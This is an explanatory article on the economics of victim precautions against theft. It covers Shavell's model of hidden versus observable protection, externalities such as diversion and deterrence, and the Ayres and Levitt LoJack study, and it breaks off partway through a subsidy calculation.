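# Victim precautions against theft and when the law should encourage them

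## How protection against theft differs from care against accidents

A precaution against theft is anything a potential victim does or buys to make theft less likely, less profitable or easier to trace, such as locking a door, barring a window, hiring a night guard or hiding a tracker in a car. People spend a great deal on precautions. *The Role of Private Action in Controlling Crime* (Cook and MacDonald, 2011) reports that the United States had more than a million security guards in 2008, compared with just over 800,000 police officers, and other precautions are harder to count. Economists and lawyers study precautions because they affect people other than those who take them. A barred window may send a burglar next door, or it may lead him to give up burglary. Precautions that are sensible for one owner can therefore be wasteful or far too limited for society as a whole.

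Someone leaves a $1,000 bicycle unlocked outside a shop, and a thief rides away on it. A $20 lock would probably have stopped him. The practical question for lawmakers is whether the law should push owners to buy and use one.

Owners seem better placed than anyone else to prevent theft of their property. Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, points out that a person can lock his own house far more easily than a state employee could, and often knows better where its weak spots are. But the law has reason to encourage precautions only if owners would take too few on their own, and their being best placed to take them doesn't show that they would.

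Accident law is the natural place to look for help because economists have studied a similar-looking problem there since the 1970s. In an accident case, either of two parties could have reduced the harm, and a court has to decide who pays.

### Drivers and pedestrians

In the standard model, an injurer spends *x* on care and a victim spends *y*. The expected loss *L*(*x*, *y*) is the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it does, and it falls as either party spends more. The aim is to minimize *x* + *y* + *L*(*x*, *y*), not to prevent every accident, which would usually cost too much. Dharmapala and Hoffmann (2002) write the problem in this form in *Bilateral Accidents with Intrinsically Interdependent Costs of Precaution* and trace the model to Brown's 1973 analysis.

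Suppose a driver's care costs $40, a pedestrian's costs $20, and an accident does $1,000 of harm.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Accident risk | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| Driver only | $40 | 6% | $60 | $100 |
| Pedestrian only | $20 | 7% | $70 | $90 |
| Both | $60 | 2% | $20 | $80 |

Both the driver and the pedestrian should take care. The driver's care avoids $40 in losses if the pedestrian is careless, which only just covers its cost, but $50 if she is careful. A court therefore can't decide how careful one of them should be without also considering the other.

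The table also shows why the tempting answer about the bicycle is wrong. Early writers on accident law, including Calabresi, called the party who can prevent the accident more cheaply the "least-cost avoider". Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that this idea assumes either party can prevent the accident alone. In the table, the pedestrian can take care more cheaply, but leaving everything to her still costs $10 more than having both take care.

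With no liability, the driver spends nothing on care. The pedestrian bears every loss herself, so she spends $20 to save $30, and the total cost is $90. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident he causes. If damages fully compensate the pedestrian, as they could if the accident only destroyed her laptop, she has no reason to spend anything on care, and the total cost is $100 whether or not the driver takes care. With these numbers, the total cost is $10 higher under strict liability than with no liability.

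A rule of negligence with a defence of contributory negligence does better. The driver pays only if he took less than due care and the pedestrian took hers. Courts set due care at the level that minimises total cost, which in this case means that both must take care. Each party then expects to bear the following, counting the cost of care:

| Who takes care | Driver bears | Pedestrian bears |
|---|---|---|
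| Nobody | $0 | $100 |
| Driver only | $40 | $60 |
| Pedestrian only | $70 | $20 |
| Both | $40 | $40 |

The pedestrian does better by taking care, whatever the driver does. If he is careless, care costs her $20 and carelessness costs her $100. If he is careful, care costs her $40 and carelessness $60. The driver can work out that she will take care, in which case care costs him $40 and carelessness $70, so he takes care too. No other pair of choices is stable, because at least one of them would gain by switching.

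This result does not depend on the defence. Without it, a careless driver would expect to pay $70 or $100, so he would still choose to spend the $40 on care. A driver who has taken due care owes nothing, so the pedestrian bears her own losses, which is reason enough for her to be careful. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, makes this point and adds an exception. If some drivers are negligent anyway, a pedestrian may take too little care in the hope that a driver who hits her will be negligent and have to pay. The defence removes that incentive.

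This analysis rests on some generous assumptions, which Dharmapala and Hoffmann list: litigation costs nothing, courts and parties make no mistakes about the risks, and nobody is too poor to pay. It also assumes that the table includes everyone whose risk changes. That assumption is easy to overlook with drivers and pedestrians, because a pedestrian who looks both ways doesn't make a pedestrian across town any worse off.

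### When the injurer is a thief

A thief wants the theft to happen and keeps the proceeds, whereas a driver doesn't want an accident. In their textbook *Law & Economics*, Cooter and Ulen put conduct on a scale that runs from careful through negligent and reckless to intentional and cruel, and they draw the line between civil wrongs and crimes just before intentional harm. In the model, theft is different in kind from an accident, because *x* in accident law is money that the injurer spends to make harm less likely, while a thief spends time and effort to bring the harm about. The only "care" he can take is to refrain from stealing, which means giving up whatever he would have gained.

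It is also less clear what belongs in *L*. Cooter and Ulen ask about a thief who smashes a $100 car window to take a $75 radio. Is the cost to society the $175 that the owner lost, or only $100, since the thief now has the radio? *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) offers a way to think about this. The radio is a transfer from the owner to the thief. But if thieves compete with each other, the time, equipment and risk of prison they put into stealing will add up to roughly the value of what they take, and those are real costs. On that reasoning, the answer is nearer $175.

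The thief's freedom to choose his victim matters more for the lawmaker. A burglar can walk down the street and compare houses, whereas a careless driver hits whoever happens to be in the road. What one household does about its windows therefore changes the burglary risk for its neighbors. Economists call this an externality, meaning a benefit or harm from someone's action that falls on others and that the person therefore ignores.

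Take a street of ten identical houses where a burglar breaks into one house a year and takes $1,000. Each household expects to lose $100. One of them pays $60 a year for an alarm with a sign outside, and the burglar stays away from it. That household has saved $100 for $60. The other nine now expect to lose about $111 each, and the street as a whole is $60 poorer. If all ten buy alarms and the burglar carries on as before, each is out $60 and no safer than at the start. (If ten alarms persuade him to give up, the street has spent $600 to save $1,000, and the alarms were a good idea after all.)

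Owners can just as easily buy too little protection. Suppose a $200 device does not protect the house where it is installed, but leads the police to the burglar and stops his thefts. It would save the street's residents $1,000 a year in total, but only $100 of that would go to the buyer, so no resident would buy it alone.

Clotfelter (1978) pointed out in *Private security and the public safety* that a single victim's incentive to reduce crime may differ from that of victims as a group. Clotfelter's model counted only the welfare of victims and did not explicitly describe how thieves behave. Shavell later modeled thieves' behavior explicitly and divided the benefits of a precaution into diversion, theft reduction and deterrence.

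Becker made a similar point about punishment. If one shop raises the chance that its robbers are convicted, robberies there should fall steeply, because robbers can go to other shops. If every shop does the same, robbers have no easier target, and total robberies should fall by proportionally less. Becker thought the response was probably "much larger" for a single victim than for crime overall. A shopkeeper who judges a precaution by its effect on his own shop will therefore tend to overestimate how much it reduces robbery across the town.

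Cook and MacDonald observe that private security would have no public value if it only redistributed crime. They cite a review by Guerette and Bowers of 102 evaluations of crime-prevention measures, which found that displacement of crime to other places was about as common as a fall in crime nearby. Where displacement did occur, it tended to be smaller than the direct reduction in crime. It therefore seems extreme to assume that every alarm simply sends the burglar next door. But an average over many kinds of measure is weak evidence about any particular lock or alarm, and lawmakers have to decide about particular ones.

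### Why threatening the thief is not enough

None of this would matter much if the law could deal with thieves as it deals with drivers, by making them face the cost of what they do. For Becker, a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of his time. Write *Y* for what he gets from the offence, *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment in money terms and *U* for the utility of a given sum. His expected utility is then

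*pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*),

which falls when either *p* or *f* rises. The product *pf* is the expected sanction, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. It is all that matters about punishment to a thief who is risk-neutral, meaning that he treats a one-in-four chance of losing $4,000 the same as a certain loss of $1,000. Precautions act on other parts of the formula as well as on *p*. A tracker makes conviction more likely, while a safe cuts what the thief can expect to carry off.

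In principle, a large enough *f* makes up for a small *p*. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) show that if an act does $1,000 of harm and the authorities detect a quarter of offenders, a fine of $4,000 makes the expected fine equal to the harm. But a thief with only $500 can't pay $4,000. His expected fine is at most $125, so he still expects to gain by stealing a $1,000 bicycle.

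Becker mentions a study in which about half of those convicted of misdemeanours could not pay their fines, and says this kind of shortfall is why prison is a major punishment for serious crimes. But prison costs the public money, whereas fines bring some in. The probability of punishment is also hard to raise, because most crimes never reach the police, according to Brian Forst in 1999, quoted by Cook and MacDonald. Suing is no substitute, because a victim gains nothing from a judgment against someone with no money.

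The owner of the bicycle therefore bears her own loss, as the pedestrian did in the accident example when there was no liability. The pedestrian took care without any prompting. Likewise, the owner will buy the $20 lock if it lowers the chance of losing a $1,000 bicycle by more than two percentage points. If it lowers the chance by less, the lock isn't worth buying to her. So the fact that she could have prevented the theft cheaply is a poor argument for pushing her to buy a lock. A good argument has to show either that her lock also protects other people or that someone else pays when the bicycle is stolen.

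Field, of the research unit at Britain's Home Office, took the second line about cars. Field put the cost of car theft in the United States in 1985 at $6 billion, or about $45 a year for every car, and calculated that a few hundred dollars of built-in security per car would be worth the money. Owners had little reason to pay for it, because most of the cost reached them as insurance premiums and government spending and not as losses of their own. (This is the pedestrian under strict liability again, with an insurer in place of the driver.)

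A precaution can also cost other people money. Cook and MacDonald report that at least 94% of burglar alarm activations in the United States are false, and in 2000 the police answered 36 million false alarms at a public cost of $1.8 billion. Alarm owners don't pay for those visits, so they have reason to buy too many alarms.

### The tools

So a lawmaker may want more precaution or less of it, depending on the case, and has six main ways to change how much people take:

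- A penalty on the careless: fine owners who leave property unprotected or, as some writers have proposed, punish thieves less when the victim was careless.
- A mandate: require the precaution outright, as Field wanted for security in new cars.
- A subsidy: pay part of the cost where owners would otherwise buy too little. Shavell suggests devices for printing an owner's name on household goods.
- A tax: charge for precautions that owners overbuy. This suits alarms better than habits such as locking up, which officials can hardly observe.
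- Liability: let the people whom a theft goes on to hurt sue the owner who made it easy.
- A condition on the remedy: withhold some legal protection from owners who took too little care, in the way that trade-secret law protects only information whose owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret.

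## A model of window bars and hidden safes

Whether owners buy too much protection or too little depends largely on what a thief can see before he chooses a target. Iron window bars are an observable precaution because a burglar can see them from the street and try another house. A bedroom safe is a hidden precaution (economists say "unobservable") because he learns about it only once he is inside. Shavell built his 1991 model around this difference. The model has many identical households and many identical thieves, all risk-neutral, and no police.

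### What households and thieves choose

A household spends *x* on precautions. (In the accident model, *x* was the injurer's care, but here it is the victim's.) A thief who gets in takes *s*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, but by less with each extra dollar.

The thief chooses how much effort *e* to put into stealing. One unit of effort gets him into one house, so *e* is also the number of houses he enters. The effort costs him *c*(*e*) in time and trouble, and each extra house costs him more than the last. He maximizes *e* · *s*(*x*) − *c*(*e*), which means that he carries on until the next house would cost him exactly what he would get from it:

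*s*(*x*) = *c*′(*e*).

If all households spend more, he gets less from each house and stops sooner. With *t* thieves and *h* households, the chance that a thief enters any given house is

*p*(*x*) = (*t*/*h*) · *e*(*x*),

which also falls as *x* rises. One household among thousands can't noticeably change how much thieves steal overall. But thieves know from experience what a typical house yields, even if they can't see into a particular one. So if every house has a safe, burglars find out that burglary pays badly, although they never see a safe from the street.

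Protection can therefore help in three ways. A burglar who gets in may leave with less, which Shavell calls the theft-reduction effect. Or a burglar may choose another house, which is the diversion effect. And if protection is common enough to make theft less profitable in general, thieves steal less, which is the deterrence effect.

### Four levels of spending

A household choosing a hidden precaution takes the risk of entry *p* as given, because thieves can't see what it has bought. It minimizes its expected loss plus its spending, *p* · *s*(*x*) + *x*, so it spends until the last dollar saves it exactly a dollar:

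−*p*(*x*)*s*′(*x*) = 1.

The left-hand side is the theft-reduction effect, and nothing else enters the household's calculation.

If thieves can see the precaution, the household's risk depends on how its own spending compares with everyone else's. Write *p*₁ for the change in its risk when it alone spends a dollar more. The condition becomes

−*p*₁*s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)*s*′(*x*) = 1,

where the new first term is the diversion effect.

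Now suppose that all the households decide together, as the owners in a condominium association might. Diversion drops out, because a burglar who leaves one barred window only finds another next door. But a joint decision does change how much thieves steal overall, so the households minimize *p*(*x*)*s*(*x*) + *x* with that in mind:

−*p*′(*x*)*s*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)*s*′(*x*) = 1.

The first term is now the deterrence effect.

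The social optimum is different again, because Shavell counts thieves as members of society. If a safe lets a burglar take only $1,000 instead of $1,400, the household is $400 better off and the burglar is $400 worse off. The goods are a transfer, and their value cancels out. What remains is the money that households spend on protection and the effort that thieves spend on stealing, which per household comes to *x* + (*t*/*h*)*c*(*e*(*x*)). This is lowest where

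−(*t*/*h*)*c*′(*e*)*e*′(*x*) = 1.

Since *c*′(*e*) equals *s*(*x*) and (*t*/*h*)*e*′(*x*) is just *p*′(*x*), the condition reduces to

−*p*′(*x*)*s*(*x*) = 1.

So the social benefit of a precaution is its deterrence effect alone. The value of the goods is back in the formula after canceling out earlier, and Shavell uses an example to explain why. In his example, a precaution cuts the chance of a $1,000 theft by ten percentage points. The victim gains $100 on average. Society also gains $100, because the thief's last theft must have taken about $1,000 worth of effort. If it had taken less, he would have gone on to steal more.

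| Who decides | Effects that count | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One household, hidden precaution | Theft reduction | −*p* *s*′ = 1 |
| One household, observable precaution | Diversion and theft reduction | −*p*₁*s* − *p* *s*′ = 1 |
| All households together | Deterrence and theft reduction | −*p*′*s* − *p* *s*′ = 1 |
| Society, including thieves | Deterrence | −*p*′*s* = 1 |

Shavell's propositions follow from comparing these conditions:

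- Proposition 1: households spend less on a hidden precaution than on an observable one.
- Proposition 2a: households acting alone spend less on a hidden precaution than they would jointly agree to spend.
- Proposition 2b: they may spend more or less on an observable precaution than they would jointly agree to, because diversion may be stronger or weaker than deterrence.
- Proposition 3a: the social optimum is below the victims' joint optimum, because theft reduction benefits victims but not society as a whole.
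- Proposition 3b: households acting alone may spend more or less than the social optimum, whether the precaution is hidden or observable.

Proposition 3b is inconvenient for lawmakers because, without further information, the model doesn't support the conclusion that owners buy too many visible precautions and too few hidden ones.

### An example with numbers

These numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from Shavell. A burglar who enters an unprotected house takes $2,000, and each dollar of protection cuts his haul by about 1%, so *s*(*x*) = 2,000 · exp(−0.01*x*). If no house is protected, each has a 10% risk of being entered each year. The number of houses that burglars enter is proportional to the haul, so halving the haul halves the risk. If a single household spends another dollar on protection that burglars can see, its own risk falls by 2% because burglars are diverted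 to other houses.

For a hidden precaution, the theft-reduction effect is 1% of the expected loss, or 2 · exp(−0.02*x*). Setting that equal to 1 gives *x* = ln 2/0.02, or about $35. The same method gives $90 if the precaution is observable, $69 at the victims' joint optimum and $35 at the social optimum.

| Spending per household | Risk of entry | Haul | Cost to victims | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
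| $0 | 10% | $2,000 | $200 | $100 |
| $35 (hidden, and social optimum) | 7.1% | $1,414 | $135 | $85 |
| $69 (joint optimum) | 5% | $1,000 | $119 | $94 |
| $90 (observable) | 4.1% | $816 | $123 | $106 |

The cost to victims is what they spend on precautions plus their expected loss from theft. The cost to society is the same spending plus the cost of thieves' effort, which with these numbers is half the value of what they steal.

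Observable protection is good at keeping burglars out, but it costs society $106 per household, compared with $100 if nobody protected anything. Victims would be slightly better off if they all agreed to spend less. With the hidden precaution, they would be better off agreeing to spend more, because when they spend $35 each, they lose $16 more than at the joint optimum.

### How strongly thieves respond

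Households spend the socially optimal amount on the hidden precaution in this example only because burglars' effort is proportional to the haul. If effort instead rose with the square of the haul, halving the haul would cut burglaries by three quarters. Households would then spend $23 on the hidden precaution, while the social optimum would be $46.

What matters is the elasticity of thieves' effort with respect to the haul, meaning the percentage by which theft falls when the haul falls by 1%. Call it *η*. By definition, *p*′/*p* = *η* · *s*′/*s*, and multiplying both sides by −*p* *s* gives

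−*p*′*s* = *η* · (−*p* *s*′).

The left-hand side is the social benefit of another dollar of protection. The bracket on the right is the private benefit if the protection is hidden. So the social benefit of a hidden precaution is its private benefit multiplied by *η*.

A household stops spending when the private benefit of another dollar is one dollar, and at that point the social benefit is *η* dollars. Owners therefore buy too little hidden protection if *η* is above one and too much if it is below one. With a constant elasticity and the other numbers as before, the levels are:

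| | *η* = ½ | *η* = 1 | *η* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden precaution | $46 | $35 | $23 |
| Observable precaution | $119 | $90 | $60 |
| Victims' joint optimum | $73 | $69 | $60 |
| Social optimum | $0 | $35 | $46 |

When the elasticity *η* is one half, society would be best off if nobody bought a safe. Households still spend $46 each on safes because they care about what they lose, not about whether someone else gains it. When *η* is two, they spend half the socially optimal amount on safes. They overspend on window bars, the observable precaution, in every column, and in this example they would buy too few only if *η* exceeded three.

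In Shavell's model, *η* is large if a thief's costs barely rise from one theft to the next, because a small fall in the haul then makes many thefts not worth committing. How quickly costs rise will differ between kinds of thief and kinds of property, so a lawmaker needs evidence about the particular precaution. Ayres and Levitt looked for such evidence on LoJack, a tracker hidden in cars.

The formula also assumes that the precaution works only by shrinking the haul. A hidden tracker that gets thieves arrested makes theft less attractive through the risk of arrest as well. The owner still counts only the property she recovers, so deterrence may be larger than the effect on the haul suggests.

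### Whether stolen goods are really a transfer

These results depend heavily on the assumption that theft merely moves goods from one person to another, which is the easiest part of the model to doubt. A burglar rarely gets full value for a stolen laptop, and the buyer may want it less than the owner did. Goods also get broken in the process.

Shavell acknowledges both points in a footnote and says that they would not change the main conclusions about private, joint and social precautions. This is easy to check. Suppose that stolen goods lose a share *m* of their value, so that a thief who takes goods worth *s* to the owner gets only (1 − *m*)*s*. Deterring a theft still saves society *s*, partly in effort and partly in lost value. But each dollar's worth of goods that a safe keeps out of a burglar's bag now also saves society *m* dollars. The condition for the social optimum becomes

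−*p*′(*x*)*s*(*x*) − *m* · *p*(*x*)*s*′(*x*) = 1.

Shavell is right that the propositions still hold. As long as *m* is below one, the theft-reduction effect still counts for less socially than it does for victims, so the social optimum stays below their joint optimum. But the practical answer can change a good deal. If burglars get 20 cents for each dollar's worth of goods in the first example, and nothing else changes, the social optimum rises from $35 to $64. Households that were spending the right amount on safes are then spending little more than half of what they should. In general, the social benefit of a hidden precaution becomes (*η* + *m*) times the private benefit, so owners can buy too little even when thieves respond weakly.

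Damage from the break-in has the same effect. Deterring a thief who wants a $75 radio also saves the $100 car window he would have smashed. But a hidden precaution that only makes the radio harder to remove won't save the owner's window, so she has no reason to count the $100 when deciding whether to buy the precaution.

A more basic objection is that a thief's gains shouldn't count at all. Becker included offenders' gains in social welfare, and the economist George Stigler disagreed. Shavell also writes in his footnote that anyone who wants to count the stolen property as a loss and ignore thieves' costs should adopt the victims' joint goal as the social goal. The target in the first example would then be $69, and Proposition 2a would mean that owners always buy too little hidden protection.

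A lawmaker can use the model without settling this dispute. Counting lost value or broken windows, or counting only victims' losses, raises optimal spending on precautions above Shavell's social optimum. So if owners buy too little hidden protection even when stolen goods count as pure transfers, they also buy too little on the other views. The choice of view matters most for precautions that owners overbuy in Shavell's version. With an elasticity of one half, $46 spent on a safe is pure waste if thieves' gains count, but the joint optimum is $73 if they don't.

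(Theft may also discourage people from working, since they keep less of what they earn. Shavell leaves this out of the model, but expects owners to allow for it when choosing precautions because they bear that cost themselves.)

### How much thieves can see

In the example, a dollar of observable protection cuts a household's own risk by 2% through diversion. The size of this effect depends on how well burglars can compare houses. Shavell suggests that a burglar goes to the house that looks least protected but sometimes misjudges. The diversion effect grows without limit as his mistakes become smaller and shrinks to nothing as they become larger, leaving window bars with no more diversion effect than a hidden safe.

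If thieves could see exactly how much each household spent on protection, a household that spent one cent more than its neighbors would be completely safe, so each would keep trying to outspend the rest. Spending could settle only at a level so high that nobody stole anything, and a household might prefer to spend nothing rather than pay that much.

Shavell is agnostic about observable precautions because he allows for these mistakes. Hotte and Van Ypersele (2008), in *Individual protection against property crime*, conclude more firmly that observable protection always has a negative externality. In their analysis, a household's visible protection reduces the effort that criminals direct at it but leaves the payoff per unit of that effort unchanged. That makes sense if criminals move between targets until all of them pay equally well. A fall in the payoff from crime elsewhere then harms the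 household, since its own property becomes relatively more attractive. With hidden protection, the same fall benefits the household, and the protection deters crime in general. The two analyses seem compatible if Hotte and Van Ypersele are describing criminals who judge observable protection correctly and Shavell is also allowing for those who don't.

How much thieves see may depend on what there is to steal. *Property crime and private protection allocation within cities*, by Decreuse, Mongrain and Van Ypersele, models criminals who choose whether to pay a search cost to compare potential victims. Comparing is more worthwhile in rich neighborhoods, where it makes protection more valuable to each household. More protection in turn gives criminals more reason to compare. Rich households can end up in a "rat race" that drives criminals towards poorer areas.

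The evidence on diversion is mixed. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (Baumann and Friehe, 2012) cites a 1998 US government report that found thefts of cars with marked parts fell while thefts of unmarked cars rose. It also cites a study by Priks, who found that surveillance cameras in the Stockholm subway moved crime to the surrounding area. But *An Analysis of Precaution-Taking Behavior* (Huang, 2023) reports that Koo and Png found no significant displacement from London Underground stations with cameras to those without. Koo and Png argued that a thief will switch only if what he knows about one target is useful at another and the victims are similar enough. If so, diversion should be stronger between two parked cars of the same model than between a car and a jewelry shop.

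### Decals and cameras as advertisements

Owners can often decide whether a precaution is hidden. Shavell's example is a decal on a car window announcing an alarm that thieves could not otherwise see. The decal works only if it is unavailable to drivers without the alarm. Otherwise they will use it too, and thieves will soon learn to ignore it.

An owner who can get a reliable decal has good reason to use it, since it sends thieves to other cars. If every household in the first example can advertise its hidden device, spending rises from $35 to $90. The total cost to each household falls from $135 to $123, but the cost to society rises from $85 to $106. A lawmaker who subsidizes a device because it is hidden should therefore worry that owners will advertise it with stickers.

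But advertising protection also tells thieves that there is something worth protecting. Baumann and Friehe model households that differ in how much they own. Thieves can't see that, but they can see which houses have protection. The number of thieves is fixed, so protection can only move them around, and the authors take the victims' joint goal as the standard. If thieves could see what each household owned, households would always buy too much protection. When they can't, the answer depends on where the average haul is larger. Households buy too little protection if

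*s*₀*E*₀ < *s*ₓ*E*ₓ,

where *E*₀ and *E*ₓ are the average values of property in unprotected and protected houses, and *s*₀ and *s*ₓ are the shares that a thief can expect to take.

Suppose that unprotected houses contain $3,000 of valuables on average and a burglar takes 60% of them, or $1,800. Protected houses contain $12,000 on average, and he takes only 25%, or $3,000. Protected houses will then attract more burglars per house. When another household puts up a camera, it spreads those burglars over more houses. This helps other owners on balance, but the household isn't rewarded for that benefit, so too few households buy cameras. If protected houses contained only $6,000, a burglar would take $1,500 from each, less than from an unprotected house, and too many households would buy cameras.

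It isn't obvious which case is more common. Baumann and Friehe report that, in an American survey, households earning $15,000 to $25,000 suffered 32.8 burglaries per thousand, compared with 16.7 for those earning $75,000 or more. This may be because burglars avoid the rich, but Baumann and Friehe point out that the same pattern would appear if thieves targeted protected houses more often but succeeded less often. Their result is also less clear-cut if the number of thieves can change, because protection then affects the total amount of crime as well as its location.

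In *Hide or Show?*, Baumann, Denter and Friehe (2019) model owners who have property of either high or low value and choose whether thieves can see their defenses. An equilibrium with visible defenses always exists in their model, but one in which both types of owner hide them exists only under restrictive conditions. So even though visible protection can reveal that an owner is rich, lawmakers can't rely on owners to hide useful devices.

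### Precautions that hurt people

Safes and window bars rarely harm bystanders, but a guard dog may bite a mail carrier. Huang notes that dogs attacked more than 5,400 American postal workers in 2021. That year, a British court ruled that a man's Ring doorbell, which he said he had installed to deter burglars, broke data protection law because it recorded his neighbor.

In Huang's model, an owner chooses how harmful a precaution is and how accurately it distinguishes offenders from bystanders. For example, an owner can choose a fiercer dog to increase harm or train it better to increase accuracy. Without liability, the owner spends nothing on accuracy and chooses a precaution that is too harmful, because she ignores what the offender would have gained and the harm her precaution does to him and to bystanders.

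Liability to bystanders corrects part of this. Under strict liability, the owner pays for every bystander her dog bites, so she spends the right amount on training. Huang finds that she still keeps too fierce a dog, because she ignores the offender's interests. On the victims-only view, those interests don't count, so the harm to bystanders is the only harm she was ignoring, and strict liability leads her to choose the right dog as well as the right amount of training.

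Under negligence, she pays only if she trained the dog less than the law requires. She again chooses the right amount of training, but her choice of dog may differ. Suppose a slightly fiercer dog would need $50 more training to meet the legal standard, and with no extra training its extra bites would cost $30. Under negligence, the fiercer dog costs her the extra $50. Under strict liability, it costs her only $30 more at the margin, because any extra training pays for itself by reducing her liability. She would therefore choose a gentler dog under negligence than under strict liability. If the figures were reversed, she would choose a fiercer one.

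The right rule also depends on how hard the state pursues offenders. In Huang's model, tougher law enforcement leaves fewer people for the dog to deter, so owners choose less harmful precautions. *A Theory of Crime and Vigilance* (Vásquez 2022) finds that when victims spend more on vigilance than they expect to lose in property, higher penalties can increase crime. The government may then do better to subsidize vigilance than to raise penalties. Hylton (1996) gave a further argument for encouraging precautions once the model includes police and courts. When a theft happens, the public pays part of the cost of enforcement, and the victim has little reason to take that into account.

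## LoJack in American cities, where thieves could not tell which cars had it

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police activate the transmitter remotely and follow its signal in specially equipped cars and helicopters. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has LoJack, so in Shavell's model it is a hidden precaution. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used LoJack to estimate how much a hidden precaution protects people who haven't bought it.

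A LoJack buyer is more likely to recover her car if it is stolen, but her purchase doesn't make thieves less likely to take it, because they can't tell it from other cars. So if car theft falls after LoJack comes to a city, nearly all the benefit of that fall goes to other people.

### A device without a decal

LoJack started as a trial in Massachusetts in 1986. RCR Wireless' *LoJack system aims to keep car thieves in check* put the usual recovery time at two to 24 hours, and the company refunded the price if nobody located the car within 24 hours of the report. In its owner's manual, LoJack (2017) called its product the only recovery system that worked directly with the police. The company gave police forces the tracking equipment free, according to a press release carried by The Auto Channel (1999). But it needed an arrangement with the police in each place before it could sell there, so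 LoJack spread slowly. South Florida followed in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and by the end of 1994 there were 12. This made the study possible, because cities still without LoJack give some idea of what would have happened to car theft without it.

Owners who can advertise a hidden device usually have good reason to do so, but LoJack came without a decal. A commenter on Crooked Timber's *Lojack as a collective good* (2004), a blog post, had asked a salesperson why. The answer was that thieves would tear a marked car apart to find the transmitter, which could be in about 25 different places. Another commenter thought the point was to let thieves take protected cars so that the police could catch them. Both explanations may be right. On the second, the benefit to the public depends on the company refusing its customers something they might well want. (A later programme in Mexico,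 where thieves could tell which cars had LoJack, tests how much the secrecy matters.)

### Theft in 57 cities

The data covered 57 cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, according to *Lojack*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture slides on the study. Ayres and Levitt also collected figures on local economic conditions, police and the age of the population.

LoJack tended to arrive in cities with more car theft. Those that got it had 0.018 car thefts per resident a year, compared with 0.012 across all 57 cities. Comparing theft levels alone could therefore make LoJack appear to cause car theft. A more useful comparison is between the change in theft after LoJack arrived in a city and the change over the same years in cities without it.

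The timing of LoJack's entry into cities could still bias estimates of its effect. The effect will look too small if LoJack entered when theft was rising and would have kept rising, and too large if it entered when theft had peaked and would have fallen anyway. The need for police cooperation helps a little, because the company couldn't freely choose when to enter. But police are probably more willing to cooperate when car theft is bad, so this doesn't remove the problem.

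*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the working paper, reports that after LoJack was introduced, car theft fell by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Vásquez cites a 17% fall in LoJack cities after four years, when no more than 2% of cars had the device.

The Boston figure became the best known. Schneier (2005), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Security Countermeasures*, quotes a *New York Times* column that credited LoJack with the whole 50%. That is too much credit, because a before-and-after figure for one city includes everything else that changed there. The study's more useful estimate is that every three LoJacks installed in a central city prevented one car theft a year.

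The figures are reasonably consistent. Vásquez cites a rate from the study of 25 thefts a year per 1,000 cars. A 17% fall would prevent about 4.25 of those thefts. At three trackers per theft prevented, that would take 13 trackers, or 1.3% of cars, which is within the 2% limit.

Ayres and Levitt found no appreciable change in other crimes, which is good evidence that the fall in car theft in LoJack cities was not just part of a general fall in crime.

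The evidence that thieves didn't turn to other crimes is weaker. In American crime statistics, stripping the wheels and radio from a parked car counts as larceny, not car theft. The slides show that in 2005 the United States had 417 car thefts and about 3,000 other property crimes per 100,000 people. If car thefts fell by 17% and another property crime replaced each one, the other crimes would rise by little more than 2%, which would be easy to miss.

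Thieves don't seem to have moved to the suburbs, because theft also fell in the rest of the state, though by less than in the central cities. They may have switched to older cars, since buyers mostly had LoJack fitted to new ones. A complete switch would have left total thefts unchanged, because the totals include old cars, but a partial switch fits the results. In that case, owners of old cars gained less than everyone else or even lost.

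### What one tracker was worth

Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas, the social benefit of another LoJack was 15 times its social cost, and the buyer received less than 10% of that benefit. Both results can be roughly reproduced from a few of their figures. The average theft cost about $4,000 if the car had no LoJack and $1,000 if it did, because the police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack and only about 60% of stolen cars overall. The $600 installation fee was equivalent to $97 a year.

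| Per tracker, per year | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts of other cars prevented | ⅓ × $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Smaller loss if thieves take the buyer's car | 0.025 × $3,000 | $75 |
| Total benefit | | $1,408 |
| Cost | | $97 |

LoJack's benefit is 14.5 times its cost, and the buyer gets about 5% of that benefit. An uninsured owner facing the average risk of theft would pay $97 to save $75, so she wouldn't buy it. She would buy it if her risk were above 3.2% a year, which agrees with NBER's statement that LoJack was worthwhile for uninsured owners in high-crime areas. If an owner has theft insurance, most of the $75 goes to her insurer.

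The calculation leaves out the cost of police time spent following signals and the cost of jailing the thieves. These costs would cancel the net benefit only if they exceeded $50,000 for each LoJack car stolen.

It also matters little whether society counts thieves' gains. The $1,333 comes from deterrence, a benefit that remains in Shavell's analysis even when theft is only a transfer. Car theft is a poor example of a transfer anyway, because Vásquez suggests that a thief may get only about 20% of what a car is worth to its owner. Even if he got that 20% without effort and society counted it as a gain, the benefit to other owners would still be $1,067, or 11 times the cost of the tracker.

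### The subsidy this implies

The usual rule is to set a subsidy equal to the benefit that the last unit brings to other people. With a benefit of $1,333, the rule seems to imply that the government should give away the trackers and pay people more than $1,200 a year to keep them.

But the figure comes from cities where hardly anyone had LoJack, and it can't hold as more people buy it. If 1,000 cars had 25 thefts a year, 75 trackers would prevent all of them at that rate, so the benefit of each extra tracker has to fall well before that point.

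How fast it falls is a guess, since the data stop at about 2% of cars. Suppose that each tracker per 1,000 cars cuts whatever theft remains by about one seventy-fifth. With *L* trackers, the number of thefts is then

25 · exp(−*L*/75),

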